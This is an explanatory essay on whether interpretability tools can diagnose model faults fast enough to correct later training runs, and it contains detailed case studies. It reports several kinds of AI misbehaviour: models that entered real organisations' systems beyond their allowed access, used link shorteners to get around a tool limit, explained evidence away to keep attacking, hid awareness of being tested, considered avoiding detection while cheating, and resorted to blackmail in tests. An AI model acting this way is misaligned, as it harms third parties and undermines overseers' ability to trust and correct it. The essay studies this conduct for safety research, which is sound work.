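# Whether interpretability diagnosis can keep pace with faster AI development cycles

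## How developers look inside a misbehaving model to correct the next one

Interpretability is the study of the computations an AI model performs between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. Researchers can use it to diagnose misbehavior. When a model cheats on a task or accesses a computer system without permission, for example, they can examine its internals, usually alongside transcripts and training data, to try to work out why. If the cause lies in how the developer trained the model, the developer can train the next one differently. This work takes time, and developers keep training new models in the meantime.

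### How a model is made and corrected

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The resulting network can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains the network to imitate example conversations, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. During training, the developer saves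 and tests intermediate versions, called checkpoints, before releasing the finished model.

Hardly any of a model's behaviour comes from a rule that somebody wrote down. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the Claude developer Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes the same observation: people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Developers therefore can't trace a model's misbehaviour to a faulty line of code, the way a programmer can with an accounting program.

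A developer can address a fault in a finished model by adding an instruction to its prompt, filtering its outputs, or giving it a little extra training. These remedies are quick, but they may only hide the fault, and the next model may well have it again. A more lasting correction changes the next model's training, for example by removing the bad examples or repairing the grader that gave high marks for cheating. The developer needs the root cause to do this, meaning a feature of the training or the data whose change would have prevented the misbehaviour. Using a root cause to change how the next model is trained is called root-cause feedback.

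Developers often try to train a fault away without knowing where it came from. Identifying a fault doesn't guarantee that they can remove it. After security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them partly to two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model.

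### Tools for reading and changing activations

As a model processes text, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers called an activation. Activations encode what the model has computed so far, such as that the text is a poem or that the user seems upset, but nobody can see this in the raw numbers. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, because most of them respond to many unrelated words and ideas. This happens because the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

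The simplest tool is a probe. A researcher collects the model's activations on texts that have some property and texts that lack it, such as true and false statements, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. Running a probe takes little compute, but it detects only the property the researcher chose to test for. It also shows only that the information is present in the activations, which doesn't prove that the model used it.

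Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first deciding what to look for. It is a second network, trained to approximate each activation *h* as a weighted sum of directions, *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, under a constraint that keeps nearly all the weights *f* at zero for any one activation. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, then represents one recognisable concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating. He also thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would leave many still unidentified. A person or another model still has to work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it.

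Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, produce sentences instead. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first takes an activation and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training pushes both towards a close match, which the researchers measure as

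fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average of all activations. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method is based on the idea that a description good enough to rebuild most of an activation must contain much of its information. But the formula doesn't require the description to be true or readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary text summaries, but it is still sometimes false. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The theme tends to be right even when the details are wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens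 and then check them by other means.

One such check is steering. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation *h*, or subtracts it, and watches what happens. If the behaviour changes as predicted, that is evidence that the direction helps cause it, which reading the activation alone cannot show. In a small example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), turning down a single feature connected with refusal raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions from 48.1% to 93%. Results are often less clear-cut. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description in which Claude planned to end a couplet on "rabbit", edited it to say "mouse", and steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two descriptions. The steering worked about half the time.

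### From symptom to root cause

An investigation starts when somebody notices the model misbehaving, which may happen in tests before release or in the company's own use of the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases of both kinds. In one case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it used link-shortening services to get around a limit on its web tool. Finding such behavior can be laborious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through hundreds of millions of stored transcripts.

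A case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked through before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 shows the later steps most clearly. Early checkpoints of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, for no apparent reason. Researchers need examples they can rerun with changes to study a fault like this, so the team gathered five transcripts, each with a switch into a different language.

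The next step is to form hypotheses. The user's message in the Russian transcript mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause of the Russian reply. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

The developers also read the model's internals with a natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared. The descriptions suggested that the model had picked up on faint, misleading cues and become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, not English. In all five transcripts, the model represented the language it was going to use well before it wrote a word in it.

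The researchers used this finding to search the training data, where they found malformed examples. The prompts had been translated into English, but the responses had been left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs presumably learns to guess which language an English prompt might have been translated from, and to answer in that language.

The last step in a full diagnosis is to repair the suspected source, train again, and see whether the fault goes away. Without this test, the root cause remains a well-supported guess. Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers can use a smaller model or restart from a late checkpoint, though the result may not carry over.

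The model's behavior in the Russian case had both an immediate cause and a root cause. The immediate cause was what the model internally represented about the user's native language when it acted, and the root cause was broken training data. Interpretability tools mostly reveal the immediate cause. Tracing it back to the root cause also requires access to the training data and some investigation.

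Finding the immediate cause of a fault can help developers correct it even if they don't know where it came from. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study the same kind of unwanted language switching. They found that the features of a language become excessively active when a model switches into it, and used that finding to guide extra training against the problem. However, a successor trained on the same data would probably need the same treatment.

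The Russian case is also unusually simple, because anyone can see the fault in the output and the data behind it were plainly broken. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, warns that the data behind a more serious fault might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible. Motivated reasoning could easily be a fault of the second kind, picked up from thousands of tasks that each look harmless. It would still have a root cause in principle, but developers couldn't remove that cause by deleting particular training examples.

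### Amodei's race

Amodei's essay is the best-known statement of the worry that interpretability may not keep pace with AI development. He argues that outward testing is worst at finding the faults that matter most, above all deception, because a deceptive model may lie when asked whether it deceives people. Developers will therefore have to look inside the model. In 2025, he estimated that a dependable "MRI for AI", a scan that finds most of what is wrong with a model, was likely within five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. But AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the scan is ready, so he describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence".

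Amodei wanted more researchers working on interpretability, disclosure rules for AI companies, and export controls on chips. Export controls might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of that time to let interpretability catch up. Anthropic also set a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The essay's main evidence that the methods could find real faults was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to identify it. More than one team succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

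The target covers detection but not diagnosis. A scan that reliably detected a tendency to cheat would not show which part of training had produced it.

At the end of 2026, the record is mixed. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders, which did not exist when Amodei wrote, in pre-release audits of two models. Commercial interest has also grown. OpenAI spent part of 2026 in talks to acquire or partner with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. But in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still found an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they warned that it may widen as models grow. By the autumn of 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had become much less hopeful about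 the field's most ambitious vision. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up the new view by saying that this vision is probably dead.

### Two teams change course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in December 2025 that they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They say that progress towards that goal, including their own, had been disappointing, and that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, where large models work through long tasks in complicated settings. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had expected probes built on their features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, but no longer thinks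 they are worth the effort that the field was putting in.

"Pragmatic interpretability" replaced the old programme. Researchers pick a task that stands in for a real safety problem and has a measurable result. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new methods only when those fail.

One example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but researchers realised that the model had become good at recognising tests. They built a steering direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this crude method. The case is a good argument that diagnosis can be fast, since a partial understanding was enough to rescue the audit. But the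 steering only corrected the measurement and did not by itself explain what in the training had made the model so alert to tests. A developer who wanted to change that in the next model would have had more work to do.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking for results within ten years steers people away from important science, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work that way. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The second view seems right for diagnosis in the short run, because a developer with a misbehaving model needs an answer before the next training run and cannot wait for a theory of neural networks. The first commenter may still be right about models that the simple methods cannot handle.

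Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims now include tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes and catching misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, though some basic science continues. One reason Lindsey gives is that AI systems have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and somebody has to establish why and explain it to the public. Lindsey commits a team to finding causes, whereas Nanda and colleagues mostly offer a way of choosing research problems.

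### Written reasoning explains less

Lindsey's other reason concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models usually write out before they answer or act. It is the easiest evidence for investigators to get, because anyone who wants to know why a model did something can start by reading it, without special tools. This works only as long as the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

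Newer models need to write out less of their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators can therefore no longer rule out a motive just because it doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Neither result means that these models habitually hide their motives, though, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when the task is long.

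Earlier models also showed signs of this. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, natural language autoencoders showed signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. The autoencoders sometimes make things up, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but random errors would less easily explain the difference between tests and real use. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the same tool indicated that the model was internally considering how to avoid detection.

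Diagnosis is much slower when investigators have to use a natural language autoencoder instead of reading the model's chain of thought. A person or another model can read a whole chain of thought quickly, but an autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run one over every token of a long transcript. Investigators therefore have to decide where in the transcript to look before they know what they are looking for.

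## What keeping pace would mean

Whether an investigation finishes in time depends on how soon the next training run starts. If a team takes three months to explain a fault and the next run starts in six, the team has the explanation three months before the run. If runs start every month, about three will start before the explanation is ready.

Developers can fall behind even when each diagnosis is quick. New cases may arrive faster than investigators can close them, or most faults may never be investigated. Delay, backlog and poor coverage have different remedies, so a developer that wants to catch up needs to know which problem it has.

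### Delay

The diagnosis time, *d*, runs from the moment somebody notices a misbehaviour to the moment developers have a cause they can act on. The training interval, *G*, is the time between the starts of successive training runs in which they could correct that cause. Suppose somebody notices a fault just after a run has started. The next runs start after *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on, so by the time investigators have the cause,

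number of further runs begun = ⌊*d*/*G*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

In a hypothetical case where diagnosis takes 6 weeks and runs start every 26 weeks, the result is 0 because the cause is known 20 weeks before the next run. If runs start every 4 weeks instead, 6/4 rounds down to 1, so one more run starts with the cause still in place. If diagnosis takes 52 weeks and runs start every 8 weeks, six more runs start with the cause still in place.

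This is the best case because it assumes somebody notices the fault just after a start, with the whole interval ahead. Somebody who noticed it a week before the next start would miss that run too. If faults turn up at random moments, the average number of missed starts is *d*/*G*. In the 26-week example that is about 0.23, so nearly one fault in four would still miss a run. The formula also leaves out the run already under way when somebody notices the fault, and that run's model will probably have the fault as well.

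### Backlog

Suppose λ new cases arrive each month, each needs *s* investigator-months of work, and the developer has *c* investigators. New cases add λ*s* investigator-months of work each month, and the team can do *c*, so the backlog grows when λ*s* > *c*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team of 10 investigators gets 4 new cases a month and each case takes 3 investigator-months. The team then gets 12 investigator-months of new work each month and can do 10. It closes about 3.3 cases a month, so after a year 8 are waiting. If the developer then hires 4 more investigators, the team can do 14 investigator-months of work each month and will clear the queue in another year, but an investigator working alone will still need three months for each case.

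Hiring can therefore clear a backlog even if each investigation takes as long as before. It also shortens *d* by removing the wait before an investigation starts. With 8 cases ahead of it and 3.3 closing each month, a new case waits about 2.4 months before anyone opens it. Assigning several people to one case may speed it up, but only to a point, because they all have to wait for the same test model to finish training. Cases arrive unevenly, so a team with barely enough people will still have queues after a busy month.

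### Coverage

A team can have no backlog simply because it never looks for faults, so keeping pace also depends on coverage, the share of serious faults that anybody examines. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody knows how many serious faults there are.

The search that followed the security incidents of summer 2026 is a good example. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as severe. That is fairly reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but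 a filter for internet access would reveal little about, say, a model that misleads its users in ordinary conversation. The company's assessment covered only three of the four incidents in depth.

Progress on a known fault can also make coverage look better than it is. In earlier tests, Claude models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on those tests, researchers explored a broader range of simulated settings and found other concerning behaviour.

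### Why release dates are the wrong clock

Outsiders mostly see the release interval, the time between a developer's public releases. It can be very short. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four successive Gemini Flash models with cards dated between May and September 2026. But a new version number doesn't always mean a new pretraining run. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is not a modification of an earlier model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed three months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes it as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older card for the training data.

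If a fault came from Gemini 3 Pro's pretraining data, even an instant diagnosis would not have removed it from the pretrained network that 3.1 Pro appears to share. OpenAI seems to have worked in a similar way. GPT-5.5 was its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Releases in between, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, therefore did not each bring a new chance to correct the pretraining data, so counting releases would make diagnosis look later than it was.

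Developers can repeat post-training more often than pretraining, sometimes more than once for a single release. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5 with different post-training before choosing one. *G* can therefore be much shorter for a bad reward or a bad set of example conversations than for a fault in the pretraining text, and a single developer has several training intervals at once.

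Which interval applies depends on where a correction would work, which may not be where the fault began. Anthropic believes the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*), which would place its origin in pretraining. Anthropic considered three explanations for why the behaviour survived into the finished model, and settled largely on gaps in its safety training, which had let Claude fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Developers could fill those gaps in post-training without removing such text from the internet. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation.

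The training interval can also change on its own. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January, according to a statement by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

### Late, missing, wrong and unusable answers

One example of a late diagnosis involves a trivial fault, ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that use of the word had risen by 175%. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this did not seem especially alarming at the time. The habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4, and investigators then traced it to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem.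 OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so for that model it added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. The investigators had compared outputs and training data, not the model's internals, but an interpretability diagnosis made at the same time would also have been too late for GPT-5.5's training run.

The late diagnosis was still useful because OpenAI could apply it to later runs, but the delay had made the repair bigger. The habit had spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt, and the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Developers often train models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a rewarded habit can enter the next model's training data and persist after the reward is removed. OpenAI therefore also filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality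 but still used more of these words than GPT-5.4 had. The formula for delay counts missed runs but not this kind of spread.

A fault can fade before anyone explains it, as seems to be happening with the motivated reasoning (Anthropic calls it "biased reasoning") behind the security incidents. Anthropic put its models through twelve simulated scenarios and had another model score the fault from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 6, while the recent Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Nobody had been tracking the fault closely across training runs, and a search of the training data found no definitive root cause.

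By the definition above, that diagnosis is unfinished despite the improvement, and a fault that disappears for unknown reasons can return. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, but its successor, Mythos 5, went back up to about 4. Anthropic had left some early alignment exercises, which reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, out of the released version of Mythos 5 because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises, and the average was 2.8. Had the company known earlier what the exercises did, it might have kept them.

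A quick answer may also be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gave a provisional explanation, which the company promised to update. Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that its real targets were part of a simulation, which its written reasoning repeatedly mentioned. By early September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from midway points in its transcript, edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding transcript were much more likely to recognise a real system.

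The two accounts call for different repairs. If the problem was only a misconfigured test, the developer can disconnect the test from the internet and leave the training unchanged. If the model distorts evidence to suit its task, the developer also needs to change the training. *d* should therefore end with the answer that holds up, not the first one a developer publishes. Prompt disclosure is still a good idea, and Anthropic says it was why the first analysis was limited.

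A correct reading of a model's internals can also be hard to use. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a Qwen model to tell hazardous cases from benign ones. The probes reached an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen hazardous case had a 98.2% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The information was there, but the model's answers often did not reflect it. They then tried four interpretability methods for correcting the answers while the model ran, and the best fixed only a minority of the errors.

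Basu and colleagues did not retrain the model, so their result leaves open whether root-cause feedback would have worked. It does show that developers can know what a model represents and still be far from knowing what to change. Learning what a model represents would not end the period measured by *d*, because developers would not yet have a cause to act on.

### How long a diagnosis stays useful

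An explanation in terms of a model's internals can go out of date as soon as training continues. Barez and colleagues point out that different checkpoints may encode the same things along different directions, so a feature found in one checkpoint can't be assumed to carry over to the next. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Fitting a mathematical map between the old and new activations restored the probes' access, but investigators would have to repeat this repair as training went on.

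Sparse autoencoders also go out of date. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models through five generations of training on model-generated text and found that an autoencoder made for the original model fitted the later ones badly. The mismatch was largest in the deeper layers, which are often the most interesting. Training the autoencoder a little more largely restored its ability to reconstruct activations. However, probes that used only its few most informative features still performed worse than before, so investigators might have to work out again which features matter.

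Tools don't always need replacing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used one fixed autoencoder to compare a base model with checkpoints from its later reinforcement learning. For each feature *f*, the researchers calculated the drift

Δ*f* = (average activation at the last checkpoint) − (average activation in the base model)

A positive value means training strengthened the feature, and a negative value means training weakened it. These values could help investigators find which stage of training produced a fault, if the old autoencoder still fits the new checkpoints reasonably well. A good fit seems more likely for models that share a pretrained base.

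Knowledge of a root cause tends to stay useful longer than the tools used to find it. The half-translated examples that made Claude answer in Russian would mislead any similar model trained on them, even if it used different directions to represent language. That knowledge stops being useful when developers no longer use the data or reward in question. Anthropic examined the January incident less closely partly because it involved an early checkpoint of an older model, trained on a significantly different mix of tasks. This is a sensible way to ration investigators' time, and it means that the size of a backlog can overstate its importance, because some of the old cases matter less.

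### What would count as evidence

To show that it is keeping pace, a developer would need to record when it noticed each serious fault, when it confirmed the cause, and when the next training run that could use the finding began. It would have to confirm most causes before those runs began, and models trained without the suspected cause would have to be free of the fault. The number of unresolved cases, including those investigators gave up on, should not grow from year to year. Outside auditors who search the same models, or plant faults for the developer's team to find, should find few serious faults that the team missed.

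Diagnosis is falling behind if developers regularly start training runs with serious faults still unexplained, even if they eventually explain them all. It is also falling behind if open cases pile up, or if users and outside auditors keep finding serious faults that the developer never examined. A fall in misbehaviour would not by itself show that diagnosis is keeping pace, because misbehaviour can fall without anyone knowing why, as in the unexplained decline in biased reasoning.

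## How long internal investigations take

Developers seldom publish enough dates for outsiders to time an investigation, but Anthropic did for four security incidents in 2026. In each, a Claude model working on a simulated hacking exercise gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models were Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, and an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

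### From the first incident to the full assessment

Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises noticed the open connection at the time. Anthropic started looking into it only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of a test environment.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 reaches an outside system |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents takes place |
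| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing transcripts and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its partner and begins contacting the affected organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes a first account |
| August | It finds the fourth incident, the one from January |
| 31 August | It attributes the incidents partly to two faults in its models |
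| 1 September | It issues the system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 September | It publishes the full assessment |

The full assessment came 47 days after Anthropic identified the first three incidents. Noticing the incidents took longer, about three months for the earliest April case and about seven for the January one. This delay doesn't count towards the diagnosis time, but developers keep training and releasing models during it. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 each had an incident after the January one.

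Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate investigation of all four incidents. Anthropic gave METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement covered eight weeks, with an option to extend. Eight weeks from the announcement on 9 September was 4 November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

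In the meantime, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers part of a report Anthropic wrote in August. The reviewers worked only from that report and called their review relatively lightweight, so it is not a result of the eight-week investigation.

### What each method added

Anthropic began by scanning transcripts, first 141,000 and later 481 million. AI agents did the July search and found the three incidents within a day. The agents missed some transcripts, which employees found only while gathering material for METR. Scanning can show that a model reached a real system but not why, so the researchers had to read individual transcripts. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and one contained more than 2,000 actions.

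The researchers mainly read the chain of thought, which led to the July explanation that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic revised that explanation in September and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

Another conclusion from July also proved unreliable. The internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack once it recognised a real company. Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models respond better. When researchers later reran the model from the same point, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the original result may have been luck.

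The strongest evidence against the July account came from comparing how Mythos 5 judged the same tool outputs during its run and in isolation. Researchers showed each tool output from the run (whatever a program or website had returned to the model) to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In the rest, it described the evidence as part of the simulation (72%) or did not address the question (27%).

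The two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But even when the original model did answer, it almost always answered "simulated". Mythos 5 could evidently recognise a real system, but something about the preceding transcript stopped it from doing so. The internal research model showed a smaller gap. While it was deliberating about its surroundings, it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, whereas a separate copy labelled 66% as real.

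The researchers used follow-up questions to find when this bias set in. They cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recorded the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible effect in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to its harmful plan, but its answers became less candid as it carried out the plan. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to nearly zero.

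Mythos 5's answers were also inconsistent. The share that acknowledged harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. However, these answers depend heavily on wording. "What's going on?" often got a different response from a direct question about the internet.

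The same method pointed to a different fault in Opus 4.7. When asked whether its target was a real company, the model said yes 89% of the time, so it had not mistaken the internet for a simulation. But it also said it had permission 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had granted that permission, it answered every time that nobody had. A developer would presumably correct this by training the model to check authorisation, which might do little for a model like Mythos 5 that explains away signs that it is acting in the real world.

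The researchers then examined the models' internals with two tools, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in ordinary text. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the lens picked up words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested something real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had explicitly written that the environment was simulated.

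The autoencoder's output also suggested rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model had called its actions harmless. The researchers counted an answer only if the signal appeared in at least three of five readings. Even so, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only mean that the model was writing out an argument, which anyone could see from the text. Anthropic called the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and weakly suggestive of a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it represented internally.

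In this case, interpretability supported a conclusion the researchers had already reached by other means, and the main findings would have been much the same without the activation readings. The researchers trusted the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, partly because they had more experience with them. This was reasonable, but both sources depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, which was in doubt.

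Resampling, or rerunning a model from an edited transcript, came closest to testing what caused the actions. In reruns from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, strengthening the signs that the system was real raised the share in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The July explanation cannot easily account for the model's actions staying the same when its statements changed.

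A single line stating explicitly that the machine was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from pursuing its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. The researchers also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to access. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. The other two incidents Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

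Resampling also confirmed the different fault in Opus 4.7. Extra signs that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. The method also has weaknesses. Each rerun includes all the earlier bad behaviour in the transcript, which may encourage more of it, and Anthropic relied on other models to grade the results because there were too many for people to check.

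### The search for a cause in training

These methods explained much about how Mythos 5 came to act as it did, but not what in its training had made it that way. Anthropic looked for a root cause in several places.

The investigation started with the reinforcement learning runs. If training had rewarded biased reasoning, the habit should have become more common during each run. Classifiers found mild versions in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, for example when a model decided that it could break a rule because the tests wouldn't check for it. The rate stayed flat or fell during training, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the graders taught the habit. The mild versions may also have little to do with the severe one, since their frequency does not correlate with how models behave in later tests.

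The researchers then searched for behavior closer to the incident, in which a model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the setting was simulated. They found this in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, concentrated in tasks where the model had to operate a computer screen. Some of these tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. In training, the model was right that it was in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one.

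Exposure to such tasks is a plausible root cause, but it can't by itself explain why Mythos 5 behaved much worse in tests than Opus 5, a newer model. In the relevant families of tasks, the excuse appeared in about 0.14% of episodes late in Mythos 5's training and about 0.21% late in Opus 5's.

The clearest lead came from the alignment exercises that Anthropic had left out of the released version of Mythos 5. That version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Choosing it was an understandable mistake, because it did only slightly worse on alignment tests than the version trained with the exercises, the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable.

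In the later experiment with a broader set of exercises, the midway checkpoint scored about 5.2 for biased reasoning, where 1 is best. Ordinary training lowered the score to about 4.1, while training with the exercises lowered it to 2.8. Leaving out the exercises therefore probably made the fault worse, but including them would not have removed it. Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand where the fault came from or why it was so severe in Mythos 5.

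Newer models nevertheless misbehaved less. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercises in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic trained both newer models before it finished its assessment, and it credits other changes to training for the improvement. A developer can evidently reduce a serious fault by repairing flawed training tasks and adding good ones, without first finding its cause.

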